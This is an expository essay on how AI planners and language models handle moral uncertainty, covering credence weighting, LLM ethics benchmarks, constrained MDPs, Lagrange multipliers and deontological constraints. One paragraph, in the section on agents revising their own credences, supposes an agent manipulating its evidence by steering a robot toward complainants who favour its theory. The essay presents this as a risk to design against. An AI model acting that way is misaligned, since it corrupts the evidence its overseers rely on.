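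The weights in this calculation come from agreement among the perspectives, not from anyone's credences. The prompt uses the word "credence" only to select a perspective. A designer who was 90 per cent sure of deontology could not express that in the standard version. Dubey and colleagues also tested a weighted average that could include her credences, but they gave every perspective the same weight.

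### Milk, babies and traffic

They tested AMULED on two simulated tasks. In one, an agent crosses an 8-by-8 grid to fetch milk, calming any crying baby it reaches and waking any sleeping one. In the other, a car changes lanes to avoid collisions and can rescue elderly women with dementia who are stranded in traffic. They compared Xiao's method with a majority vote, the highest belief from any perspective, and the simple average. Each method ran for 50 episodes.

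AMULED did best on most of the ethical goals, though not on lane changes. On the milk task, its results were closest to those from taking the highest belief, so this task gives little reason to prefer its more elaborate calculation. Of the language models tested, GPT-4o-mini performed best overall, ahead of Mistral NeMo and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The larger Llama did well at driving but did not reliably reach the milk. All four models date from 2024, so newer ones might do better.

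These tasks are a weak test of moral uncertainty, because calming a crying baby or rescuing someone from traffic is acceptable under almost any theory. Dubey and colleagues did find that the perspectives differ in which ethical goals they prioritize. But the milk prompt also includes instructions to consider the distance to the milk and to focus on the immediate effect of each move. The language model's moral verdict therefore already takes the task into account, and it covers only one step. Dubey and colleagues concede that language models plan too poorly to match a well-designed reward on long spatial tasks. They recommend the system for routine, low-stakes work and leave ratings of its decisions by people or ethicists to future studies.

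### Does naming a theory produce its verdicts?

AMULED also depends on how well a language model represents a theory when a prompt names it. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues as evidence that models can follow deontology and utilitarianism when given instructions specific to each theory.

Other results are less encouraging. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) tested 14 models on 27 trolley problems under ten kinds of prompt. Models told to reason as deontologists intervened in 63 per cent of cases, barely below the 66 per cent with no moral instruction. Their explanations contradicted their choices in 14 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent by default. The intervention rate alone doesn't prove that the models misrepresented deontology, since some interventions break no duty. But in a case about self-sacrifice,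 the deontological prompt reduced agreement from 100 to 69 per cent, although many deontologists would permit someone to sacrifice herself.

The wording of a prompt can also distort a theory. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) represents deontology as an instruction to follow established rules, policies and procedures whatever the outcome. Kant would not have accepted this, because an established policy may itself be wrong. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids naming theories in its prompts, out of concern that a word like "utilitarian" would trigger the phrase "maximize welfare" without any deeper moral reasoning.

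*MoReBench* (2025) offers a more direct test. Its theory section has 30 scenarios for each of five theories, and experts in moral philosophy wrote criteria for good reasoning within each one. The 2025 models it tested favored Bentham's act utilitarianism and Kantian deontology, so a planner that used such a model for all its verdicts might represent some theories better than others. The grading is also imperfect because another language model does it. Checked against human graders on the main benchmark, it scored about 76 out of 100 on F1, a measure of accuracy, in its worst category.

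Leaving the theory out of the prompt does not make the verdict neutral. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), models from five companies labelled at least 75 per cent of their own answers utilitarian or deontological. Gemini 3 Flash labelled about 59 per cent of its answers utilitarian, while GPT-5.5 labelled between 41 and 45 per cent of its answers deontological. These labels may not describe how the models reached their answers, but they suggest that switching models could change which moral theory a planner's verdicts favour.

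Researchers are also trying to teach models the theories more directly. In *MoralReason*, An and Du start from 680 ambiguous scenarios and use reinforcement learning to train agents to apply utilitarian, deontological and virtue-based reasoning to unfamiliar cases. *Where Paths Split* (2026) changes a model's internal activity to steer it towards utilitarian or deontological judgements. Both approaches still depend on examples that someone has labelled by theory.

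A language model may describe a theory accurately but with too much confidence. Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues note in *Dropouts in Confidence* that language models tend to be overconfident. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models deciding which patient should receive a kidney could choose to toss a coin, but they expressed indecision far less often than people did. Overconfidence matters for AMULED because it uses a model's stated beliefs as probabilities. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, who surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models, add that existing tests mostly check whether models match human judgements on carefully selected cases. A robot's planner, however, has to judge whatever states the robot reaches.

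### Where credences come from

A designer can state her own credences, survey the people affected, or infer people's moral preferences by fitting a statistical model to their choices.

A common way to find groups with different preferences, like those that Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus represent in *Computer Says I Don't Know*, is a latent-class choice model. It assumes that the population contains a few unobserved groups, each with its own preferences. The probability of observing choice a is

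P(a) = Σ_g p_g · P_g(a)

where p_g is the size of group g and P_g(a) is the probability that a member of that group chooses a. Fitting the model to many people's choices gives estimates of both. In the blood-delivery case, one group might accept trespass to save five minutes, while another might accept it only to save an hour.

This method doesn't require respondents to have heard of deontology. But the groups it finds are patterns in the data, and someone has to decide whether each pattern corresponds to a moral theory. The estimated scores also reflect how consistently people choose. In the usual version of the model, doubling every score has the same effect as making a group's answers less random. If a planner added these scores across groups, people who answered more consistently could gain influence without caring more about the outcome.

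### Changing credences after training

A planner with a small, known model can solve it again when the designer changes her credences, but a reinforcement learner might have to repeat millions of training steps. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this with credence-conditioning, in which they train with random credences that the networks receive as an input. One trained system can then represent a family of compromise policies. In the trolley problem with five people on the track, raising the credence in utilitarianism from 0.5 to 0.6 makes the variance-voting agent flip the switch, with no further training.

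If the designer adds a theory or changes a theory's scores, the agent must learn again. More theories also mean more combinations of credences to cover. In steps of 0.1, there are 11 ways to divide credence between two theories and 1,001 ways to divide it among five. Ecoffet and Lehman tested only two theories at a time, so their experiments do not show how well the networks would perform with more.

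### The share of people and the chance of being right

Ecoffet and Lehman describe credence in two ways. For their voting systems, they treat it as the fraction of an imagined electorate that favours a theory. Elsewhere they say credences suggest that only one theory may turn out to be the true reward. These descriptions can justify very different credences.

Suppose that either the harm-based or the duty-based theory is true, and the designer starts with a credence of 0.5 in each. In a survey of 100 people, 60 choose the harm-based theory. If each respondent independently has a 55 per cent chance of choosing the true theory, the designer's credence in the harm-based theory should rise to about 0.98. If that chance is 50 per cent, the credence should stay at 0.5, and if it is 45 per cent, the credence should fall to about 0.02. A larger survey would give a more precise estimate of the share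 of people who choose the harm-based theory, but the designer would still not know which of these chances to assume.

Using shares as credences can also hide the respondents' own doubts. If every respondent has a credence of 0.6 in the harm-based theory, and the survey asks only which theory they find most likely, they will all choose it. The theory then gets a credence of 1, and the blood robot crosses the garden. With the respondents' actual credence of 0.6, variance normalization would make the robot ask permission, which is probably what they would want.

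The opposite mistake is to use the designer's credences to represent other people. If she gives the duty-based theory a credence of 0.02, her robot will give almost no weight to the garden owner's objections, even if 40 per cent of those affected share them. This represents the community poorly, although it may be a reasonable way for her to act on her own beliefs.

Disagreement can still be evidence against relying on a single theory. According to *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023), Bogosian argued that when views on ethics vary widely, a judgement based on any one theory is unlikely to be right. If experts divide equally among three incompatible theories, at most a third of them can be right. This is a reason not to follow one expert blindly, but it does not mean that each theory deserves a credence of one third.

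Some machine-learning research deliberately aims to predict what share of people hold a moral view. Senthilkumar (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Calibration to Human Responses in Ethical Ambiguity via Fine-Tuning*, trains models to match how people's answers divide on ambiguous cases. A well-calibrated model would output 0.6 when 60 per cent of people approve of an act. This figure is useful for predicting opinion and can be checked against a survey, but researchers have no comparable way to check the probability that the act is right.

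### Could an agent revise its own credences?

Ecoffet and Lehman's agents do not revise their own credences, and neither does AMULED. In AMULED, the weights change from state to state as the perspectives agree or disagree, but the system carries nothing over from one judgement to the next. Dubey and colleagues suggest that future versions could adjust the weights or learn them from human feedback. Ecoffet and Lehman call self-revision an ambitious goal and ask what could provide a principled basis for it.

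The standard rule for revising a credence in light of evidence e is Bayes' theorem:

new C_i = C_i · P(e | i) / Σ_j C_j · P(e | j)

Here P(e | i) is the probability of observing e if theory i is true. An agent's ordinary experience provides no evidence that favors one theory over another. For example, utilitarianism and deontology lead to the same prediction about where a trolley will go after the agent flips the switch, and differ only on how to judge the result.

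Human moral judgements might count as evidence about which theory is true. Suppose the robot has a credence of 0.6 in the harm-based theory, and a neighbour objects when it crosses the garden. If such an objection has a probability of 0.3 when the harm-based theory is true and 0.6 when the duty-based theory is true, the credence falls from 0.6 to 0.43. But these probabilities assume that people's objections depend on which theory is true. If neighbours would object equally often whichever theory is true, the robot has learned only that they dislike trespassers. Philosophers also revise their views when they find a contradiction in a theory or a case where its verdict seems clearly wrong, but a designer would have to decide how much such a discovery should change the robot's credences.

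An agent that revises its own credences could also have a reason to manipulate its evidence. Under Nash voting, each network learns to maximize its own theory's total score, and a higher credence would help it win later votes. The harm-based network might therefore learn to send the robot to people who complain about late deliveries and away from those who complain about trespassing. A designer could avoid this by keeping the revision outside the agent's control, as Ecoffet and Lehman do by supplying the credences as an input.

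## When a constraint and a reward weight give the same behaviour

Solving a constrained problem usually produces a weight for each constraint, even though the designer sets only a limit and doesn't specify a weight or credence. A planner that used this weight in an ordinary reward would often behave in the same way.

### The weight behind a constraint

A constrained Markov decision process is an MDP with several reward functions. The planner maximizes the expected total of one and must keep the expected totals of the others at or above fixed limits:

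maximize V_0(π), subject to V_i(π) ≥ c_i for every i

The duty encoding with a tolerance is an example, with penalties as negative rewards. The usual approach is to move the constraints into the objective:

L(π, λ) = V_0(π) + Σ_i λ_i (V_i(π) − c_i)

Each λ_i is a Lagrange multiplier, which is zero or positive. For fixed multipliers, maximizing L is the same as solving an ordinary MDP with the reward R_0 + Σ_i λ_i R_i. The solver, rather than the designer, sets these weights by finding the multipliers that make the maximum of L as small as possible. They depend on the limits, the scores and the transition probabilities.

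In the blood delivery, let the harm-based theory be the objective, with a weight of 1, and give the duty-based theory a weight of w. As before, the robot crosses if w is below 2/9, asks if it is between 2/9 and 8, and takes the detour if it is above 8. If the duty-based theory is a constraint instead, and the robot may randomize, the results are:

| Largest shortfall allowed on duty | Best policy | Harm score | Multiplier |
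|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | Detour | −10 | 8 or more |
| 0.5 | Ask or Detour, equal chances | −6 | 8 |
| 1 | Ask | −2 | 2/9 to 8 |
| 5.5 | Ask or Cross, equal chances | −1 | 2/9 |
| 10 | Cross | 0 | 0 to 2/9 |

The multiplier is how many points of harm one more point of tolerance would avoid. Raising the tolerance from 0 to 1 avoids 8 points, while raising it from 1 to 10 avoids only 2 more. The strict constraint and any weight above 8 both produce *Detour*.

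That threshold of 8 depends on the scores. If the patient were critical and *Detour* scored −100 on harm, the weight would have to exceed 98. If the owner's answer were almost certainly valid consent, so that *Ask* fell only 0.1 short on duty, the weight would have to exceed 80. A robot with a fixed weight of 10 takes the detour unless it scores below −12 on harm, in which case the robot asks. Under the strict constraint, it always takes the detour. For a finite list of situations, a designer can match the constraint by choosing a weight above the largest threshold, but if there is no limit to how bad a delay can be, no weight is large enough for every situation.

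Facts with no moral content also change the multiplier. In the simplified delivery problem, with a penalty of 10 for trespass and a tolerance of 6, the multiplier is 0.622 because the road route's cost is 6.22 higher than the garden route's. If the chance of staying stuck in traffic rises from 0.5 to 0.8 per step, the multiplier rises to 1.57, although the owner's rights have not changed.

### When the right weight gives the wrong policy

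With a duty limit of 0.5, the best policy is an even lottery between *Ask* and *Detour*, and the multiplier is 8. But at a weight of exactly 8, *Ask*, *Detour* and every lottery between them have the same total, −10. A planner with this weight might always ask, which breaks the limit, or always take the detour, which does more harm than necessary.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such cases are common. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a constrained one often requires a random policy. In their example, an agent moves among three places in a row. It must spend at least a third of its time at each end and as much of the rest as possible in the middle. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the problem. Under fixed weights, however, the agent stays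 at one end forever, spends half its time in the middle, or is indifferent between all policies.

The experts who edited rewards in the user study by Svegliato and colleagues were in effect searching for the multiplier by hand. Even if they found it, the solver could have returned a policy with too many violations or too few.

Learning algorithms often find multipliers by repeated adjustment:

λ_i ← max(0, λ_i − η · (measured average for i − c_i))

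Here η is a step size. The weight rises when the agent misses its limit and falls when it does better. With a duty limit of 0.5, the weight would hover around 8 and the robot would alternate between asking and taking the detour, so the final policy would depend on when training stopped. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore train the agent for many values of the weights and keep adjusting them after deployment. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the long-run averages satisfy every constraint with probability one, and the main reward is close to the best possible. In a simulation with four regions to monitor, all 100 runs met the requirements.

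The method is better suited to monitoring than to moral duties. The multiplier accumulates past shortfalls, so several trips that respect the owner's rights can allow a later trip that does not. The proof also assumes that some policy satisfies every constraint with some slack. An absolute ban on trespass cannot meet this condition because the amount of trespass cannot fall below zero.

### Trade-offs that no weight selects

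Now suppose that *Ask* scores −6 on both theories, as in the compromise that Newberry and Ord's delegates might reach. Its total is −6 − 6w, which beats *Cross* only if w is above 1.5 and *Detour* only if w is below 2/3. No weight satisfies both conditions. A trade-off is called supported if some set of weights selects it, so *Ask* is unsupported. On a graph of harm scores against duty scores, the supported policies lie on the outer edge of the convex hull, and *Ask* now lies inside the line from *Cross* to *Detour*.

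A constraint can still select *Ask*. If the planner requires a harm score of at least −6 and then maximizes the duty score, *Cross* and *Ask* both meet the constraint, and *Ask* has the higher duty score, at −6 against −10. But this result holds only among deterministic policies. If the robot may randomize, the same constraint selects a lottery with a 40 per cent chance of *Cross* and a 60 per cent chance of *Detour*, which has an expected harm score of −6 and an expected duty score of −4. This lottery mixes two supported policies.

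A strict ranking of theories, by contrast, never selects an unsupported policy in a finite problem. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, prove that some set of positive weights always reproduces a lexicographic order. With two theories and a weight of 1 on the lower one, the weight on the higher one is

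w = max (V_low^ρ − V_low^π) / (V_high^π − V_high^ρ) + ε

where π is the policy that the order selects, ε is a small positive number, and the maximum covers all states and all policies ρ that fall short on the higher theory. With the original scores and duty ranked first, the fraction is 8 for *Ask* and 1 for *Cross*, so w must be just above 8.

The proof relies on the number of deterministic policies being finite. Suppose a robot can choose any speed x from 0 to 1, saving x minutes and creating a risk of x². If avoiding risk takes priority over saving time, the robot stays still. If it maximizes x − w·x², its best speed is 1/(2w) for any w of at least 0.5, so it still moves slowly even when w is very large.

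### Lotteries over a prohibited act

Suppose *Ask* still scores −6 on both theories, but the planner instead requires a duty score of at least −6 and then minimizes harm. *Cross* fails this test on its own, but the best lottery crosses on 60 per cent of trips and takes the detour on the rest, with expected scores of −4 on harm and −6 on duty.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what the limit means. The lottery stays within a limit on a fleet's average infringements. But if the limit is a minimum standard for each delivery, the robot violates it on six trips in ten, and yesterday's detour doesn't help the person whose garden it crosses today. A designer who wants to prohibit the act outright can set its probability to zero, as in the forbidden-state encoding, so that no lottery can include it.

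Kolker and colleagues exclude random policies, partly on ethical grounds. This turns the linear program into a mixed-integer program, which is usually much harder to solve, and the planner may lose useful options. With the original scores and a duty limit of 0.5, only *Detour* meets the limit, so the harm score falls from −6 to −10.

Excluding lotteries doesn't remove chance from the outcome either. A robot that crosses whenever traffic is heavy follows a deterministic policy, but if traffic is heavy on 60 per cent of days, it trespasses as often as it would under the lottery, although the traffic explains each trespass.

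### Computing a large enough weight

A designer can also start from the behaviour she wants and calculate a weight that produces it. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, split the ethical reward into a penalty R_N for breaking norms and a bonus R_E for praiseworthy acts. They call a policy ethical if it achieves both the highest possible V_N and the highest possible V_E. Among ethical policies, they want the one that is best for the agent's own task. The problem is to find a weight w_e such that every optimal policy for the reward

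R_0 + w_e (R_N + R_E)

has this property. They prove that such a weight exists if the MDP is finite and has at least one ethical policy. Each unethical policy does worse on the ethical reward in some state, so a large enough weight makes it suboptimal, and with finitely many deterministic policies there is a largest weight to find.

The algorithm computes the part of the convex hull that weights of the form (1, w_e) can reach, finds the two policies there with the highest ethical totals, and calculates the weight at which the first overtakes the second from every starting state. In the original blood delivery, these policies are *Detour* and *Ask*, and the threshold is 8. If *Ask* scores −6 on both theories, it isn't on the hull, so the algorithm compares *Detour* with *Cross* and the threshold falls to 1.

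The test environment is a small grid called the Public Civility Game. Garbage blocks an agent's path, and the agent should push it into a wastebasket without throwing it at another agent. Reaching the goal is worth 20 and every other step costs 1. Hitting the other agent costs 10 ethical points, and using the wastebasket earns 10. The discounted values from the start are:

| Policy | Task value | Ethical value | Optimal for weights |
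|---|---:|---:|---|
| Throws the garbage out of the way | 4.67 | −5.0 | 0 to 0.52 |
| Never hits the other agent | 1.43 | 1.2 | 0.52 to 0.70 |
| Civic throughout | 0.59 | 2.4 | above 0.70 |

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set the weight to 0.71, and an agent trained by Q-learning reached the values of the civic policy in fewer than 1,500 episodes. But at that weight, the civic policy's total is only about 0.01 higher than the second policy's. The guarantee covers optimal policies, so a learner that stopped slightly short of the optimum could miss the civic one. A weight of 1 would widen the gap to 0.36, but the researchers look for the smallest weight that works, to interfere as little as possible with the agent's learning.

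The assumption that an ethical policy exists is a strong one. If the agent could earn the largest bonus only by breaking a norm, no policy would maximize both V_N and V_E, and the guarantee would not apply. With a large w_e, the agent would then trade off violations against good deeds at a rate set by the two rewards.

The weight also depends on which situations the designer includes. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) applies the algorithm to a simulated dilemma with a penalty for pushing and a reward for rescuing. The minimum weight was 0.53 when the calculation started only from the initial state and 3.56 when it covered the whole state space.

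The 2023 paper with Rădulescu handles several ranked values and requires at least one moral value to rank above the agent's own goal. Its algorithm processed problems with up to seven objectives and almost a million states in less than five hours, although the computation grows exponentially with the number of values. The journal version, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026), describes an autonomous car that learns different behaviour depending on how safety, comfort and achievement are ranked. *An approximate process for designing ethical environments with multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Mayoral Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2024) presents an approximate method for several agents that learn together.

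### Limits on the average, on each trip and in each state

Suppose a delivery route passes ten gardens. One robot trespasses in a single garden on every trip. Another trespasses in all ten gardens on 10% of trips and in none on the rest. Both average one trespass per trip, so both satisfy a limit of one in expectation. Only the first satisfies a limit of one on every trip, and neither satisfies a ban on trespassing.

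When the tolerance is zero, limiting the expected number of trespasses is the same as banning them, because a count that is never negative can average zero only if it is zero with probability one. When the tolerance is above zero, the two differ, but a small tolerance still makes trespasses unlikely. If the expected number of trespasses on a trip is at most 0.01, the chance of any trespass is at most 1 per cent.

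To enforce a limit on each trip, the planner needs a count of the trespasses so far. If the designer adds this count to the state, she can forbid every state with a count of two, and the problem is again a linear program with a probability-zero constraint. *Saute RL* (2022) similarly adds a safety budget to a learning agent's state so that the agent stays within the budget almost surely.

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, tested how much the type of limit matters in Craftax, a survival game in which killing harmless animals is an easy way to get food. They compared fixed weights and a Lagrange multiplier with a method that scores each episode separately:

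u = σ(12(k + 0.5 − v)) · R − ρ·v

Here R is the episode's game score, v is the number of violations, k is the budget and ρ is a small charge per violation. The function σ acts as a switch, close to 1 while v is within the budget and close to 0 beyond it, so a high game score cannot pay for exceeding the budget. With k = 1, the results were:

| Method | Mean game score | Episodes with more than one killing | Mean killings in the worst tenth of episodes |
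|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Score for each episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed weight | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

On averages alone, the methods offered the same trade-offs between game score and killings. The fixed weight's worse tail partly reflects its higher game score, since a stricter weight with a score of 32.9 had a worst-tenth mean of 1.18. The multiplier's disadvantage is small here but was larger in a second task, which limited how much wood the agent could cut. In that task, 55 per cent of the multiplier's episodes had more than one violation, compared with 10 per cent for the per-episode method. The study is still under review and used one game and three training runs per setting, one of which collapsed in the wood task. Even the per-episode method reduces violations without ruling them out.

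Some constraints, such as the Golden Rule encoding, apply in every state. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes these from limits on an average over states, which can hide a serious violation in a rarely visited state. Because a single multiplier is not enough for a constraint that applies in every state, *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a function that gives each state its own multiplier. It also adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation to keep training from oscillating. To reproduce such a constraint with rewards, a designer would need a separate weight for every state where the constraint affects the choice.

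## Does the choice of constraint or reward favour one view of ethics?

Designers often choose whether to encode a theory as a reward or a constraint according to the family it belongs to. *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning* (2025) presents classical utilitarianism as a basis for a reward function and deontology as a source of absolute boundaries. The review *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024) found that many researchers add ethics as one reward among several, while others impose it as a constraint. Assigning theories to rewards or constraints by family can settle a conflict between them before the designer has stated any credences.

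In the blood delivery, suppose one theory is a constraint with zero tolerance and the other is the reward. The table compares the robot's choices with those from a credence-weighted sum of the two theories' scores, at three credences in the harm-based theory:

| Arrangement | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty as constraint, harm as reward | Detour | Detour | Detour |
| Harm as constraint, duty as reward | Cross | Cross | Cross |
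| Both as weighted scores | Detour | Ask | Cross |

Swapping which theory is the constraint and which is the reward changes the robot's plan from *Detour* to *Cross*, whatever the designer believes. When duty is the constraint, the robot takes the detour even if she is 99 per cent sure of the harm-based theory.

The choice of constraint or reward could favour a view on one kind of ethical question and be neutral on another. One kind is first-order ethics, which concerns what acts are right, and utilitarians and deontologists disagree about it. A second is how to act when unsure which theory is right, which people can also disagree about, as the debate over Susan's single vial shows. A third is metaethics, which concerns what moral claims are, for example whether they can be true or false.

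### Rewriting duties as scores

In her master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Lisa Dargasz argues that designers who teach ethics through rewards commit themselves to consequentialism, the view that only consequences make an act right or wrong. She argues that designers who use rules commit themselves to deontology. Her example is a robot that delivers a package across a narrow bridge. Someone is drowning in the river, and the quickest way to reach them risks pushing another person off the bridge. If the designer uses rewards, the robot's choice depends on whether the expected reward for the rescue outweighs the expected penalty for the push. By choosing the sizes of the reward and penalty, the designer implicitly decides which duty comes first.

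Rewards can measure more than outcomes, because a reward R(s, a, s′) can depend on the action as well as on the state that follows. Ecoffet and Lehman use such a reward in their trolley problem, where deontology penalizes only the harm that the agent itself causes.

The consequentialist element is the planner's use of the scores, which it adds up over time to select the policy with the highest total. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) examine reinforcement learning with concepts from philosophical work on normativity. They suggest that calling an action right in such a system most naturally means that it belongs to the optimal policy. Rightness then derives from an amount of goodness, an order of explanation that many deontologists reject.

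Some philosophers think that nearly any moral theory can take this form. To consequentialize a theory is to find a ranking of outcomes on which the acts that are right under the theory are exactly those with the best outcomes. James Dreier and Douglas Portmore have defended this project using rankings that can differ between agents, so my breaking a promise may rank lower for me than your breaking one. Dargasz points out that philosophers dispute whether every theory can be consequentialized, and she considers it a serious limitation that reward-based agents can represent only the theories that can be.

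Even a successful rewriting shows only that two theories recommend the same acts. A Kantian could accept every recommendation and still deny that lowering a score is what makes lying wrong. This may not matter if the planner only has to act, but it matters more if the planner also has to justify its choices, because it would give a reason the Kantian rejects.

### Constraints that are not side constraints

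In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick distinguished between treating rights as a goal, so that an agent should minimize the total number of violations, and treating them as side constraints, which the agent must not violate even to prevent more violations. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney uses this difference as a test. Under this test, a theory does not contain a constraint against a type of act if it requires an agent to commit one such act to prevent several later ones.

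Suppose the blood robot can stop two other robots from trespassing by cutting through a third garden. If the designer sets a penalty of 10 for every trespass, whoever commits it, the total penalty is 10 if the robot crosses and 20 if it stays out, so it crosses. If the designer penalizes only the robot's own trespasses, it stays out. The second scheme produces the kind of agent-relative ranking that Dreier and Portmore have in mind.

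Now suppose the later trespasses would be the robot's own, because a steering fault will carry it through two gardens unless it cuts through one now to reach a repair shop. Crossing now again brings a penalty of 10 rather than 20, so the robot trespasses once to avoid trespassing twice. With γ = 0.9, it would stay out if both later trespasses were at least seven steps further away, because 20 × 0.9⁷ is about 9.57. But it would do so because later penalties count for less, not because of the owner's rights.

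Making the duty a constraint does not solve this. If every garden is a forbidden state, both policies fail and the robot has no policy to follow. If the designer uses the duty encoding with a tolerance of 10 and no discounting, only the policy that trespasses now satisfies the constraint. The planner must then make the trade that Nozick ruled out. An optimization constraint limits some quantity, and whether it works like a moral constraint depends on which quantity it limits.

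The duties encoded by Svegliato and colleagues are a problem for the claim that constraints favour deontology. They serve as constraints, but they are penalties that trade off against one another at fixed rates. Ross, whose theory the encoding simplifies, thought that deciding which of two conflicting duties was weightier took judgement in each case.

Nashed and colleagues also use a consequentialist theory, act utilitarianism, as a constraint. Suppose three actions give the other agents totals of 10, 9 and 7, and the last is the fastest for the robot. With a tolerance of 3, all three actions pass, so the robot takes the fastest, which does the least good. A classical utilitarian would call only the first action right. The constraint would require that action if the tolerance were zero, but a positive tolerance lets the robot choose any action that does enough good.

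Pass-or-fail tests leave out some moral information, whichever theory they encode. Knoks and Slavkovik explain that good and bad come in degrees, as do the reasons for and against an act, but right and wrong do not. A pass-or-fail test therefore suits a final verdict and a reward suits a measure of goodness, but people use more than final verdicts. In an example that Knoks and Slavkovik discuss, someone who has promised to meet a friend for dinner can save a drowning child only by breaking the promise. Saving the child is right, yet the promise is still a reason to go to the dinner, which explains why an apology is due.

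Neither a "moral" label nor a single reward records each reason separately. Labelling the rescue "moral" would not record the promise at all. A single reward would record it only as a slightly lower total, and Knoks and Slavkovik object that such a setup allows only one respect in which an act can be morally good. In the blood delivery example, if the road is closed, a zero-tolerance test on duty provides no basis for asking before crossing.

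### Absolute rules and small risks

An absolute rule against trespass doesn't tell the robot what to do when it is unsure whether it is trespassing. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006) illustrates this problem with a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, and nobody is sure whether he is acting on purpose. Shooting him may be a permissible defence of the ten if he is, but it is the intentional killing of an innocent person if he isn't.

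Tarsney uses a more everyday case. He has tickets to a big game but vaguely remembers promising his friend Petunia to help paint her house that afternoon. The rule against breaking promises will forbid almost everything if it lets him go only when he is certain that he made no promise, but it will almost never apply if he must be certain that he did promise before it keeps him away. The forbidden-state encoding uses the first, stricter reading.

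One compromise is to forbid an act if the probability that it breaks the rule is above some threshold, and *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008) defends a version of this view. But it is hard to explain why an act should be permissible at a probability of 0.27 and forbidden at 0.28. Thresholds also give inconsistent answers when acts are combined. Suppose the limit is 5 per cent and each of two crossings has an independent 4 per cent chance of being a trespass. Each is permissible alone, but the chance that at least one is a trespass is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8 per cent, so the same limit forbids making both.

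A planner can avoid this inconsistency within a policy by applying the limit to the whole policy, but the designer then has to decide how long a period the policy covers. Over 100 such crossings, the chance of at least one trespass is about 98 per cent, so the limit allows a robot to cross every day if it plans one trip at a time, but not if it plans the whole season. Smith and Jackson conclude that uncertainty is a fatal problem for absolutist theories.

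Tarsney's answer relies on stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of choiceworthiness, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely. He gives the game a value of 20 and painting a value of 5, places keeping a binding promise above any such value, and places breaking one below. If the chance that he promised is exactly 0.5, the probabilities are:

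| Option | At least 5 | At least 20 | Fulfils a duty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Help paint | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Go to the game | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Helping is at least as likely as the game to reach each level, and more likely to reach two of them, so he ought to help. At a probability of 0.4, the game has a 0.6 chance of reaching 20 and helping has a 0.4 chance, so neither option dominates. This comparison explains where the threshold comes from, at least in simple cases.

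The same reasoning covers moral uncertainty. In another version of the case, Tarsney knows that he was on strong painkillers when he agreed by text message to help, but he doesn't know whether such a promise binds. He ought to help if his credence that it does is at least 0.5. A planner that treats this duty as a constraint would make him help at any credence. Someone can therefore believe in absolute duties without accepting that a doubtful duty should always take priority. However, Tarsney's examples set a duty against an afternoon's enjoyment, so they don't settle a case like the blood delivery, where a rival moral theory gives a strong reason on the other side.

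Deontologists who reject absolute rules can give wrongs finite scores and maximize the expected total, as Seth Lazar does. Tarsney thinks this gives up most of what made deontology distinctive. Lazar argues in *Duty and Doubt* that the central principles of simple decision theory should not put deontologists off. His *In dubious battle* argues that the ethics of killing should not use a threshold, like proof beyond reasonable doubt in a criminal trial. Deontologists therefore disagree about whether a numerical score misrepresents their view, so a designer cannot choose between a constraint and a score by asking which one deontologists prefer.

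Absolutists have another way to cope with risk. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that absolutist theories can give enough guidance if agents ignore sufficiently small chances of violating a duty. In a planner, the result could depend on how the designer divides the possibilities. If she ignores chances below 0.001, a 0.005 chance of trespass counts. But if her model splits that chance into ten causes of 0.0005 each, and she applies the limit to each cause, the planner ignores the whole risk.

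### Credences without moral truth

Some planners treat moral uncertainty as ignorance of a hidden fact. In "Cake or Death", an example by Abel and colleagues that Knoks and Slavkovik analyse, an agent doesn't know whether the ethical act is to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. Only one ethical reward function is true, and the agent can discover which by asking a companion. Baking earns a reward of 1 if it is ethical, and killing earns 3 if it is. If asking carries no penalty, the wrong act earns nothing and both possibilities are equally likely, baking at once has an expected reward of 0.5, killing at once has 1.5, and asking first has 2. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that, on this model, killing would be the right act if the companion said so.

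That setup assumes there is a moral truth to find. Non-cognitivists deny that moral judgements are beliefs about such a truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* describes two views of this kind. Norm-expressivists hold, roughly, that a moral sentence expresses acceptance of a norm, and prescriptivists treat it as a kind of command. A command such as "Keep out of the garden!" cannot have a 0.6 probability of being true, so a credence in a moral theory looks suspect on such views.

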